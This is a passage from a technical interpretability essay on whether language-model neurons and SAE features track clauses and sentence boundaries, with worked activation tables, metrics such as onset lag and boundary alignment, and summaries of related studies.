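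The last word of a clause is harder for a unit to single out than the punctuation mark after it. A unit that peaks only on last words must rely on a prediction that the clause is ending, because the model hasn't yet processed the next token. A unit that peaks on the punctuation mark can also use the mark itself as evidence.

### Measuring a profile

Coverage and leakage count active tokens but ignore their order. Three more measures describe when the activity happens:

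onset lag = position of the first active token − position of the first token in the span

offset lag = position of the last active token − position of the last token in the span

run length = number of active tokens in an unbroken row

A negative onset lag means the unit was active before the span began, and a negative offset lag means it switched off before the span ended. For a unit that fires in many places, only the runs that overlap the span should count toward the lags.

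Suppose a unit has these activations and is at zero everywhere else in the cellist sentence:

| who(4) | had(5) | studied(6) | in(7) | Prague(8) | for(9) | ten(10) | years(11) | ,(12) | played(13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

With θ = 1, the unit is active on tokens 6 to 12, so its run length is 7. It covers six of the eight clause tokens, so its coverage is 6/8. It starts two tokens late (6 − 4) and ends one token late (12 − 11). The unit is active on one of the nine tokens outside the clause, so its leakage is 1/9. We could also compute the fraction of its active tokens that lie outside the clause, which is 1/7. This second fraction is useful when the surrounding text is long. Adding a hundred words on which the unit is inactive would lower leakage to about 1/109 but leave the second fraction at 1/7.

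The same activations give quite different results at other thresholds.

| θ | Active tokens | Coverage | Leakage | Active tokens outside the clause | Onset lag | Offset lag | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4–13 | 8/8 | 2/9 | 2 of 10 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5–12 | 7/8 | 1/9 | 1 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 6–12 | 6/8 | 1/9 | 1 of 7 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 2.2 | 8, 9, 11 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

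At a threshold of 0.1, the unit's activation starts exactly where the clause starts and continues for two tokens after it ends. At 2.2, activation ends exactly where the clause ends but no longer covers most of it, and a gap at "ten" splits the activation in two. Depending on which row they saw, someone could describe this as a relative clause unit with perfect onset or as a unit that fires on a few words about Prague.

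SAE features can also depend on a threshold, even though most of their activations are exactly zero. During training, the SAEs of Luo and colleagues keep only the largest activations in each batch of tokens, about 20 per token on average. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, and any activation below it becomes zero. An activation of 0.6 on "had" could be removed this way, and the feature would then seem to start at "studied". A gap in the middle of a clause might have the same cause.

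Run length is most informative when compared across clauses of different lengths, because the comparison can reveal a unit that only detects "who" and then stays active for a while. An average is not enough to describe either of the two lags, because a unit that starts on time in half of the clauses and four tokens late in the other half has the same average lag as one that always starts two tokens late.

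### How long the signal of an SAE feature lasts

Luo and colleagues went on to train SAEs with a memory, but they first measured how long the signals of ordinary SAE features last. Their measure uses the feature's direction, d, in the residual stream. At each token t they computed the projection p(t) = d·x(t), which is large when the vector x(t) contains a lot of that direction. The persistence of the feature after τ more tokens is

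R(τ) = (E[p(t+τ), given that the feature is active at t] − E[p]) ÷ (E[p(t), given that the feature is active at t] − E[p])

where E stands for an average and E[p] is the average projection over all tokens. Suppose a feature's projection averages 1 over all text, 5 where the feature is active, and 2 ten tokens later. Then R(10) = (2 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.25, so a quarter of the extra signal remains. A value of 1 means that all of it remains, and 0 means that the projection is back to its average.

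They applied this to the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with two types of SAE for each model and 16,384 features in each SAE. They measured R(τ) at eight lags from 1 to 512 tokens, in documents of up to 1,024 tokens, and included only features that were active at least 256 times.

As a control, they made artificial documents by joining sentences from different documents, with no two neighbouring sentences from the same source. Each sentence remained intact, but the text no longer had a continuous topic.

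In both models and both types of SAE, the median persistence was high after one token and then fell. It was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens in real documents, but reached roughly zero well before that in shuffled ones. Luo and colleagues fitted the decline with a power law, R(τ) ∝ τ^−β, where β was about 0.32 for real documents and between 0.87 and 0.92 for shuffled ones. On these curves, persistence after 16 tokens is about 41% of its value after one token in real documents and about 8 or 9% in shuffled ones.

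In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues tested whether past activations help an SAE reconstruct later vectors. For each lag τ, they took the feature activations from τ tokens earlier, multiplied each by a fitted weight, and added the result to the SAE's reconstruction. At a lag of one token, this removed 0.89% of the remaining error in Pythia with one type of SAE and 0.61% with the other. At 32 tokens, it removed 0.22% and 0.13%. In Gemma, it removed about 0.40% at one token and about 0.02% at 16. Activations from shuffled documents made the error slightly worse. The gains may be small because the current vector already contains much of what attention has copied from earlier tokens, which the SAE can encode directly. The weights were positive for 76 to 91% of features, which suggests that many features do not carry anything forward.

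These experiments are good evidence that features keep some of their signal for as long as a document stays on its subject, but they are much weaker evidence about clauses. Shuffling leaves the clauses inside each sentence intact, so any signal that lasts for exactly one clause should appear in both shuffled and unshuffled text, and comparing the two can't isolate it. The steep decline in shuffled text suggests that a typical feature keeps little signal beyond a sentence once the subject changes. But that decline is a median over thousands of features, and a minority that follow clauses could easily be missed.

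R(τ) also doesn't measure what happens between t and t + τ. A feature for music might fire on "cellist", stop firing, and fire again on "sonata" because the article is about music. Its persistence at that lag would be high even though its profile is scattered. R(τ) uses the projection rather than the activation, so a feature can also have high persistence when its activation is zero at the later token.

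One could adapt the measure to clauses by separating pairs of tokens in the same clause from pairs with the end of a clause between them. For example, the tokens "studied"(6) and "ten"(10) are both in the relative clause, while "ten"(10) and "a"(14) are also four tokens apart but have the end of that clause between them. If features follow clauses, R(4) should be higher for pairs in the same clause, even in documents that stay on one subject.

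### Information at the last token and at punctuation

A model could keep track of a clause by collecting the information it needs on one token near the end. Later tokens could then attend to that token alone, and no unit would have to stay active throughout the clause. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that models do this with sentiment (whether a text expresses positive or negative feelings).

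One experiment with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model used short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Both receive an invitation, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". Using a method called activation patching, the researchers replaced what attention copies from certain tokens with what it would have copied if the characters' preferences were reversed. They kept the attention weights fixed so the model could not compensate by attending to other tokens.

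Replacing the phrases about parties together with their commas reduced the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers by 75%. Replacing only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the two commas reduced it by 37%. The commas therefore had about as much influence as the words before them, although a comma expresses no feeling of its own.

Punctuation had even more influence relative to the words before it when the character's preference was further away. In a version where the phrases ended in full stops, the full stops had 0.29 times as much influence as the words before them. This ratio rose to 0.63, 0.92 and 1.15 when 10, 18 and 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase.

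These stories follow a template, so Tigges and colleagues also tested real film reviews. They used only reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing it only from the commas reduced accuracy to 82%, a drop nearly half as large. Removing random directions changed almost nothing. The result is more impressive because the team did not select reviews with commas right after an expression of feeling.

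#### Words and names

The last token also seems to be important for words and names that a model reads in several pieces. Feucht and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the token at a given position, or a nearby token, from the vector at that position. In Llama-2-7b, the probes became much less accurate in the early layers when the position was the last token of a name. For example, both "Wars" and "Star" became hard to recover at "Wars" in "Star Wars". This did not happen at "Star", or at most other tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens with a representation of the whole name. They found the same pattern at the ends of multi-token words.

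They then used this loss of token information to divide text into units, without telling the method where words and names began. On a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, the highest-scoring pieces included "dramatic", "twists", "low bass" and "flat ninths,". The first two are words that the tokenizer had split. "Low bass" is only part of a phrase, since the text has "low bass notes". On Wikipedia text, multi-token words or names made up 44.9% of the recurring sequences the method found with Llama-2-7b, but only 5% of those it found with Llama-3-8b. It also missed the vast majority of multi-token words and names in both models. Some of the other sequences from Llama-3-8b were longer expressions, such as "thank you for your understanding". The method therefore gives some evidence about how models treat set phrases, but it does not reliably find phrases in general.

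Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested the last token's role more directly. They took words that a model normally reads as one token and split them in two, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". If the model reassembles the word, its vector at "or" should be close to its usual vector for "poor". They then paired split words that had the same second piece, one that the model had reassembled and one that it hadn't. Copying the output of one early attention layer at the last piece from the first word to the second closed 53% of the gap between them. When words were split into as many as six pieces, the model still reassembled them at the last one.

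This result may not extend to phrases. Busigin and Pinter also tried the experiment on ordinary pairs of words, such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that suited both cases, the effect was 6.2% for ordinary pairs and 50.8% for split words. "The" and "a" differ very little in meaning, so there was not much to transfer, and a phrase like "slow sonata" might give a larger effect. But "cat" has a meaning of its own, unlike the "or" in "po-or". A model has to combine the pieces of a word before it can do much with them, while it can leave the words of a phrase partly separate.

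#### Does this happen in other tasks and models?

Later studies suggest that information gathers at boundaries in tasks other than sentiment too, but that this varies a lot between models. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used prompts that state facts such as "A is True" and then ask for the value of a logical expression. When they patched individual tokens in four models, nearly all of the effect came from the tokens that close each fact, the expression and the question.

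For the facts, this result is weaker than it looks. The two versions of each prompt differ only in one truth value, which is the last word of its fact. Because attention is causal, the words before it have identical vectors in both versions, so patching them could not have any effect. The result for the expression is more convincing. Where the expression came after the facts, any of its tokens could have carried information about the changed fact, but the last one had by far the most influence.

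In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules. One layer at a time, they either set the vectors at full stops and question marks to zero, or kept only those and zeroed the rest. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, in one of the DeepSeek model's 24, and in none of Gemma's. But in GPT-2's later layers, most of the effect came from the question mark, which is at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. The model would need to bring information there whether or not it used punctuation to summarize sentences.

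A more specific test from the same study supports the idea for full stops. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. In GPT-2 this worked best at layer 4, the layer where replacing the words of the sentence had stopped working, probably because information had moved from the words to the full stop by then. In the DeepSeek model, the success rate jumped to around 60% at the same layer, compared with about 20% in the layers on either side. The replacement had almost no effect in Gemma.

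Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, tried to reconstruct all the preceding text from the vectors at a single token. In every model they examined from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, this was easiest from punctuation and determiners, such as "the" and "a", and hardest from nouns. Determiners usually open a phrase, so they don't fit well with the idea that information gathers at the end of one. Perhaps tokens with little meaning of their own have more room for information about what came before. In the SAEs with a memory that Luo and colleagues trained, the features with the longest memory also fired unusually often at punctuation and conjunctions.

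Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted punctuation from the input, and models did worse on two benchmarks. For example, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on a test of academic knowledge fell from 43.0% to 41.9%. This is weak evidence about where models store information, since text without punctuation is also harder to parse and unlike most training text.

#### Summaries and boundary markers

Our measures will miss any information about the relative clause that a unit holds at the comma after the clause. The comma is token 12, just outside the clause, so a unit active only there has a coverage of 0 and a leakage of 1/9. These numbers correctly show that the unit has no span response, but they don't distinguish a unit that detects commas from one that represents what the clause was about.

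A feature's label may not show whether its activation at a punctuation mark depends on the words before it. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists several SAE features as detectors of full stops at the end of sentences, and one that also fires on small words that mark a change of clause, such as "to" and "even". A feature with such a label might fire equally at every full stop, or more strongly after some sentences than others. To find out, we can keep the punctuation and change the words before it. If "who had studied in Prague for ten years" becomes "who had worked in a bank for ten years", the activation of a plain comma detector at the comma should stay about the same, while that of a unit that represents the clause's content should change.

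## How a clause-long response is computed, and why in the middle layers

The model recalculates a neuron's activation at every token, and only attention can mix information across positions, as *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) notes. The attention in layer 10, for example, reads the vectors that layer 9 produced, and a neuron in layer 10 adds its output afterward. Layer 11 can read this output at later tokens, but the neuron cannot. Recurrent networks, an older design, differ because a unit's state at one word feeds into its state at the next.

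### From words to a threshold

Before a neuron can respond to clauses about music, the early layers usually have to identify the words. If the tokenizer splits "sonata" into "son" and "ata", neither token relates to music on its own. Early attention layers combine them at the last token, as in the experiments of Busigin and Pinter, and the vector at "ata" can then contain a direction for musical works.

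Attention then brings evidence from earlier words to the current position. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes its own weights and copies its own kind of information. At position n, a head adds

output(n) = Σ α(n,i) vᵢ

where α(n,i) is the weight it gives to token i, vᵢ is the information it copies from that token, and the sum runs over tokens 1 to n. The weights add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average. Some heads put nearly all their weight on one token, such as the previous one. When a layer spreads its weight almost evenly, a plain average over the sequence approximates it well.

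Heads also differ in what they copy. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes some heads that behave, on average, as if they selected tokens only by their type and by which tokens tend to occur together. Other heads mainly move information that depends on context. One head in layer 5 seems to carry an abstract idea of degree or limitation, which the model has computed from the surrounding construction. A head of the simpler kind could pass on the information that a musical word occurred nearby, but a head can pass on the information that somebody is playing music only if earlier layers have already computed it.

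The neuron then activates if w·x, which measures the musical evidence in the current vector, exceeds a threshold set by the negative offset b.

### A worked example

Take a sentence in which a clause about music comes between two stretches that have nothing to do with it:

The(1) bus(2) stopped(3) outside(4) the(5) town(6) hall(7) while(8) a(9) quartet(10) played(11) a(12) slow(13) sonata(14) ,(15) and(16) the(17) driver(18) ate(19) his(20) lunch(21) on(22) the(23) steps(24) .(25)

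The clause is "while a quartet played a slow sonata" (8–14). Let the early layers assign musical evidence of 4 to "quartet", 2 to "played", 4 to "sonata" and 0 to everything else. One head gives equal weight to the last eight tokens, including the current one, and the neuron has a threshold of 0.6:

activation = ReLU(average evidence − 0.6)

At "played", the evidence in the last eight tokens adds up to 4 + 2 = 6, so the average is 6/8 = 0.75 and the activation is 0.15. The right-hand columns of the table show the values if the head averaged only over the current clause.

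| Token | Evidence | Average, last eight tokens | Activation | Average, current clause | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| while(8) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a(9) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| quartet(10) | 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.73 |
| played(11) | 2 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| a(12) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| slow(13) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| sonata(14) | 4 | 1.25 | 0.65 | 1.43 | 0.83 |
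| ,(15) | 0 | 1.25 | 0.65 | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| and(16) | 0 | 1.25 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| the(17) | 0 | 1.25 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| driver(18) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| ate(19) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the eight-token average, the neuron turns on at "played", three tokens after the clause begins, and turns off after "driver", four tokens after the clause ends. It is active on 4 of the 7 clause tokens, and three of its four highest activations fall outside the clause, on the comma, "and" and "the". Because the average includes earlier tokens, the neuron is active on "a" and "slow" although neither word supplies any evidence. We want this behaviour from a span response, but the same averaging also keeps the neuron active on "driver".

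Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. At 0.4 the neuron turns on at "quartet" but stays on until "lunch", seven tokens too late. At 1 it turns off one token sooner than before, but covers only "sonata". A shorter window of three tokens does better here, turning on at "quartet" and off after "and". But neither window would do well on the earlier minimal pair, in which either a cellist or a goalkeeper "played for an hour", because the subject comes eleven tokens before "played", too far back for either window to reach.

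Stacking attention layers extends how far back a model can reach. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), which deals with models whose attention is limited to a window of recent tokens, points out that only the first layer reads raw tokens. Every later layer reads vectors that may already contain information from further back. With a window of W tokens, each attention layer can extend the reach by up to W − 1 tokens. Two layers with windows of eight can therefore reach back 14 tokens, the distance from "hour" to "cellist". This is a maximum, and the information may not survive both steps. Many models also have heads that can attend to the whole text, so distance alone rarely makes a second layer necessary.

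Averaging over the current clause works much better. It turns the neuron on at "quartet" and off after the comma, covering 5 of the 7 clause tokens with only one token of leakage. But the head now has to exclude the words before the latest boundary. At "and", it has to ignore "quartet", even though the vector at "quartet" can't contain any sign that the clause has since ended. One possible solution is for an early head to copy a mark from the opening word of each clause to the words that follow, and for a later head to give most of its weight to tokens with the same mark as the current one. The model would first need to recognize the opening word, and it would sometimes be wrong, since the sentence could have continued "a slow sonata, and a quick waltz".

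### Context neurons in the first layer

Heads that average over a long stretch of text really exist, and their effects can be worked out from a model's weights. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, did this for the first layer of GPT-2 Small. He approximated each attention weight as

α(n,i) = posᵢ · contentᵢ ÷ Σ posⱼ · contentⱼ

where pos depends on the position of the earlier token relative to the current one and content depends on which token it is. Compared with the true attention patterns, the approximation typically moved about 5% of the total weight to different positions. Some first-layer heads focus on nearby tokens and some spread their attention almost evenly. In others the weight declines slowly with distance, and Gibson chose six of these.

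The denominator is awkward because it depends on every token in the text so far. But in a head that spreads its attention widely and doesn't much favour particular tokens, the denominator averages over so many tokens that it hardly changes within a text. How much it varies depends on Σ posᵢ². For a head that spreads its weight evenly over N tokens, this sum is 1/N, so it is 0.125 for eight tokens and 0.002 for 500. Gibson found that the denominators were also fairly similar across texts, so he measured them on a single "calibration text" and treated them as constants. The combined input from the six heads to neuron j then becomes

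input to neuron j ≈ Σ posᵢ · sⱼ(xᵢ)

where sⱼ(xᵢ) is a fixed score for the token xᵢ. This is a linear summary of the surrounding text, in which every token contributes its own score regardless of the others. To find out what a neuron responds to, one can sort the vocabulary by score, without searching through millions of passages.

For one neuron, the highest scores include "favour", "centre", "BBC" and "Melbourne", and the lowest include "color", "defense", "mom" and "Texas". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English and was not active on the calibration text. Gibson found hundreds of first-layer neurons like this, including neurons for astronomy, religion and computer code. A neuron with high scores for "song", "guitar", "concert" and "jazz" was labelled "Music Production and Performance". The language model DeepSeek R1 wrote such labels from lists of the top 50 tokens.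 It was told to leave out neurons that it found inappropriate or that had too many odd tokens, so the published list is not a fair sample of the selected neurons.

Gibson compared the formula with what the six heads actually contributed on 1,000 random texts. At each position he replaced the current token with "the", so that the contribution he measured came from the surrounding text and not from the word itself. The median correlation was 0.95, and the median unexplained variance was 14%. The formula was less accurate for texts with an unusual proportion of common words such as "the" and "of". On text from the Bible, it consistently underestimated the input to the neuron that responds to religious texts.

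These neurons show that averaging followed by a threshold does occur in language models, but they are poor candidates for clause detectors. The six heads average over a much longer stretch than eight tokens, so a single clause about music would be only a small part of the sum, and its effect would fade slowly after it ended. A sum of scores also ignores how the words fit together. "The cellist played while the goalkeeper watched" and "The goalkeeper played while the cellist watched" contain the same words, so their sums would be almost identical at the end, although the musician is the one playing only in the first.

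Gibson's method covers only the first layer, and it suits models that add position information to the token vectors, as GPT-2 does. Many newer models instead encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares. A head in such a model might favour different tokens at different positions, which makes it much harder to separate the effects of position and content.

### How far back each layer integrates

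In *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows* (2023), Skrill and Norman-Haignere tested whether deeper layers use longer windows, and whether those windows stop at boundaries, as the clause average does in the example. They used the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers. They took 600-word passages from a collection of ordinary English, removed punctuation and capital letters, and swapped one word at a time for another that was likely in the same context. For each unit, they recorded how much its activation changed at the swapped word and at each later word. The unit's integration window is the average change Δ words after the swap, divided by the change at the swapped word.

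The best fit combined two kinds of decline:

change(Δ) ≈ c(Δ + 1)^−a + (1 − c)e^(−bΔ)

The exponential term soon becomes negligible, while the power-law term falls more and more slowly. The parameter c sets the power law's share at distance zero.

| Parameter | Median in an earlier layer | Median in a later layer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.108 (layer 1) | 0.274 (layer 11) | the slow decline gets more weight |
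| b | 4.386 (layer 2) | 0.697 (layer 6) | one word later, the exponential is at 50% of its starting value instead of 1% |
| a | 1.022 (layer 3) | 0.512 (layer 12) | seven words later, the power law is at 34% of its starting value instead of 12% |

So a word's influence lasts longer in later layers. In LLaMA, a larger model, the windows also lengthened with depth, mainly because the power law's share increased. In an untrained GPT-2 model, the windows were flat apart from a peak at the swapped word, so the pattern comes from training.

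To test whether the windows follow structure, Skrill and Norman-Haignere joined five sentences of 12 words each, again without punctuation. Word 12 ends the first sentence and word 13 begins the second. One can swap word 13 and measure the change at word 17, then swap word 12 and measure the change at word 16. Both pairs are four words apart, but only the second pair spans the sentence boundary. If a window depends only on distance, the two changes should be equal on average, but if it follows sentences, the change across the boundary should be smaller.

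The researchers averaged this difference over a range of distances. Its median at sentence boundaries rose from 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12, while elsewhere in the text it stayed close to zero. They found a similar rise with sentences of 8 and 36 words and with noun phrases of six words. They did not test clauses separately, but since windows followed both noun phrases and sentences, they probably also follow the clauses in between.

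Joining unrelated sentences changes the topic at every boundary, so some of the effect may come from the topic change rather than grammar. The effect was smaller with passages from real paragraphs, but it still grew with depth. The windows only partly follow the boundaries, since the previous sentence still has some influence. The results are also medians over all the units in a layer, so they could obscure a few units that follow clauses closely, as could the persistence figures of Luo and colleagues.

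#### Other evidence on windows

Two other methods support the finding that windows lengthen with depth. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) removed earlier context from a passage token by token and recorded how strongly a neuron still responded to the last important word. Averaged over 100 neurons per layer, the response fell more slowly in later layers than in early ones, so neurons in later layers needed more context to regain full activation. The averages changed smoothly, but a typical neuron's activation jumped when one particular word entered or left the context. Such a neuron depends more on a few important words than on a gradual build-up of evidence.

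*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) uses 262,144 passages to estimate how much information the vectors in Llama 3.2-1B contain. This amount grew with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. That happened later in deeper layers, as one would expect if their windows are longer. The estimate is an average across passages at fixed positions, from the first token to the 1,024th, so it can't show whether the windows stop at sentence boundaries.

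*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), however, estimates how much each word in a short context contributes to the prediction through a given layer, and finds that the most recent words contribute a larger share in deeper layers. This may not contradict Skrill and Norman-Haignere, who measured any change in a unit, whether or not it affected the output. A late layer could contain plenty of information about distant words while the next token depends mostly on recent ones.

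Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, had models predict the next word from a 100-word text. They kept the last 1 to 20 words intact, removed, shuffled or replaced the rest, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The change shrank as the intact part grew, and dropped sharply once that part included the whole current sentence. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 both showed this pattern in English and Chinese, and in Qwen2.5 it varied little between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters.

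The effect nearly disappeared when Liu and Ding deleted the last punctuation mark. They conclude that models rely on explicit markers rather than grammar itself. Another experiment used a marker closer to a clause boundary, a comma followed by a word such as "and" or "but". In English, the effect was weak in Qwen2.5 and absent in GPT-2, but both models showed it clearly in Chinese.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere had removed all punctuation and still found that late layers tracked sentence boundaries. One possible explanation is that GPT-2's activations reflect grammatical boundaries that have little effect on its predictions. The choice of texts may also matter, since Liu and Ding used real articles, where each sentence is usually relevant to the next. Their study supports the idea that models are sensitive to sentence boundaries, but it can't confirm that this sensitivity increases with depth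 because they did not measure individual layers. It also raises the possibility that a unit whose response seems to end with a clause is mostly responding to a comma.

### The argument for the middle layers

The worked example gives a reason to expect responses to clauses after the earliest layers. A fuller argument also explains why they should come before the last ones:

1. Facts about the current clause, such as its subject matter or its type, help to predict many of the tokens that follow.
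2. A model can compute these facts only after it has identified the words.
3. The last layers mainly work out which token to output.

The conclusion matches the rough progression that Elhage and colleagues saw in their SoLU models, from tokens to abstract concepts and back to tokens. But each premise needs some qualification.

#### Do facts about a clause help with many predictions?

The best direct evidence concerns facts about a text that hold for much longer than a clause, such as its language. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) studies neurons that detect German text. When the researchers fixed one such neuron at its average activation, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by more than 10% on German text. But most of the 229 context neurons they studied had no noticeable effect on the loss in either German or English.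 Those neurons may be of little use, or other neurons may do the same job when one is missing.

Knowing that a text is German helps with every token in it, while knowing that a clause is about music may help with only seven. Tracking one clause must therefore help less, although clauses are so common that the benefit could still add up. I think clause-level facts are useful, but that doesn't mean a single unit has to track them.

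#### Must the words come first?

Gibson's first-layer neurons can detect subject matter even though only the first layer's attention precedes them, so no earlier layer has put the word pieces together. Some of their strongest evidence comes from the pieces themselves. The highest scores for the neuron that detects Commonwealth English include "recogn" and "organis", while "recognize" has one of the lowest, probably because GPT-2 has a single token for the American spelling and splits the British one. A fragment can therefore be good evidence about a text even when the model hasn't identified the word it belongs to.

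Early layers also represent some simple facts about structure. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes SAE features that track how far the current token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. These were prominent before layer 10, whereas features that track position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. Tracking the distance from the last full stop is much simpler than finding the end of a relative clause.

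The premise is more plausible when the response depends on how words combine, as with the cellist and the goalkeeper. The model has to connect "played" with its subject, which requires moving information between them after it has identified "cellist". This doesn't have to take many layers, and the argument doesn't establish how many. In principle, a model with 12 layers or one with 64 could do it in the third layer, which could reasonably count as approaching the middle only in the 12-layer model.

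#### Are the last layers different?

There is good evidence that many late neurons help choose particular tokens, and some of them depend on phrases. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) describes attention heads in GPT-2 that activate a neuron predicting "as" only in expressions such as "as early … as" or "as high … as". The neuron depends on the earlier "as" and the adjective but predicts one word, so it would be active when that word is due, and not necessarily throughout the phrase.

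The results of Skrill and Norman-Haignere fit the argument less well, because sentence boundaries influenced the last layer of GPT-2 more than the first. This may be partly because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers add unless something removes it. If a neuron in layer 6 detects a clause about music, the direction it writes can still be present in layer 12. An SAE trained on layer 12 could then find a feature for the clause, even if no neuron in that layer responds to it. The argument therefore applies more to where neurons compute a response than to where SAEs find it.

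#### Content and structure

The argument applies less to content responses than to structural ones. A response to a subject such as music can start in the first layer if a rough count of musical words is enough. It needs more layers if it has to stop at the end of the clause or depends on who is doing what.

For a structural response, the start of a clause could also be easier to compute than the end. In the cellist sentence, one head that attends to the previous token is enough to detect that "who" follows a comma. A later head could keep attending to "who" during the relative clause, which would keep a neuron active on "Prague" and "ten". For the neuron to switch off at "played", however, the model has to compute that "studied" is already the verb of the relative clause and that "played" belongs to "cellist". A unit that only detects the opening could therefore appear several layers before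 one that finds the correct end.

Some structural facts are also more useful in late layers than the general topic is. Whether a relative clause is still open affects whether the next word can be the main verb, and an earlier "as" affects whether another should follow. So even if most of the computation that identifies the clause happens in the middle layers, neurons near the output may still respond to its structure, especially where that structure limits the next word.

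## Whether activity follows phrase and sentence boundaries

A unit can be active for most of a clause and still switch on and off in the wrong places. The neuron in the bus example stayed active for four tokens after the music clause ended. To find out whether a real unit follows grammar, we have to compare where it switches on and off with where phrases begin and end, and then rule out other reasons for a match.

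### Boundary alignment

A unit switches between two neighbouring tokens if it is active on one and inactive on the other. Its boundary alignment is

(switches at phrase edges ÷ all switches) − the same fraction for switches placed at random

A unit's activity can easily match phrase edges by chance. The cellist sentence has 17 tokens, so there are 16 places where a unit could switch, and the nine phrases we picked out have edges at nine of them. If a unit switches on once and off once, at two random places, there is a 30% chance that both are phrase edges. Only three of the places are clause edges (before "who", after "years" and before the full stop), so the chance that both switches fall on clause edges is 2.5%. Researchers should therefore choose the type of phrase before they look at the unit.

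Another option is to measure how much the active tokens overlap with the span. Sajjad and colleagues describe a score that Mu and Andreas used for whole sentences. It divides the number of sentences that both activate a neuron and contain a concept by the number that do at least one of the two. The same score works for tokens. A unit active on tokens 6 to 12 shares six tokens with the relative clause (4–11), and together they cover nine tokens, so the overlap is 6/9. But a unit active on tokens 4 to 6 and 9 to 12 also scores 6/9, even though it starts on time and has a gap in the middle, while the first unit starts late. Overlap is therefore better for finding candidate units than for checking where their activity starts and stops.

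A high alignment score can have several explanations besides grammar, and each needs its own control.

| Explanation | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | a sentence has many phrase edges | shuffle the boundaries, for instance by using the edges from another sentence of the same length |
| Punctuation | a unit switches off at every comma | use clauses without commas |
| Typical phrase length | a unit switches on at "who" and stays on for eight tokens | use clauses of very different lengths |
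| Repeated word classes | a unit responds to nouns, which often end English noun phrases | use nouns in the middle of phrases, such as "sonata" in "a sonata competition" |

Comparing against shuffled boundaries rules out only chance alignment. The unit that stays on for eight tokens would still match real boundaries better than shuffled ones, since it starts where real clauses start and often stops near where they end. The punctuation control matters because Liu and Ding found that sentence boundaries had almost no effect on a model's predictions without the last punctuation mark. Word classes are the hardest to control for.

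### Frequency tagging

One way to test whether activity follows phrases is to make all the phrases the same length and check whether the activity repeats at the same rate. Neuroscientists call this frequency tagging. Frank and Yang (2018), in *Lexical representation explains cortical entrainment during speech comprehension*, describe an experiment that Ding, Melloni and colleagues published two years earlier. People listened to a steady stream of one-syllable words that formed sentences such as "dry fur rubs skin", each with two phrases of two words. Magnetic recordings of their brain activity had peaks at the rates of the words, the phrases and the sentences. With Chinese sentences made of a one-syllable verb and a three-syllable noun or noun phrase, there was no significant peak at the two-syllable rate.

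An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, adapted this method to individual MLP neurons in six language models: GPT-2, Gemma, Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4. They used English sentences of four words, such as "pink toys hurt girls", and Chinese sentences of four syllables. The procedure has five steps:

1. Join the sentences into one long text and record each neuron's activation on every word, or on every syllable in Chinese. If the tokenizer splits a word, average over the pieces.
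2. Pretend that the words arrive four times per second. A sentence then comes around once per second (1 Hz) and a phrase twice per second (2 Hz). The model has no clock, so this choice only provides convenient units.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the activations vary at each frequency.
4. Shuffle the neuron's activations 1,000 times and transform each shuffled version. Keep the neuron if its original value at 1 Hz or 2 Hz lies outside the middle 95% of the shuffled values.
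5. Repeat the experiment with the words of each sentence in random order. For each neuron, compare its standardized amplitude with its amplitude in this control, and keep it if the difference is at least two standard deviations above the average for all neurons.

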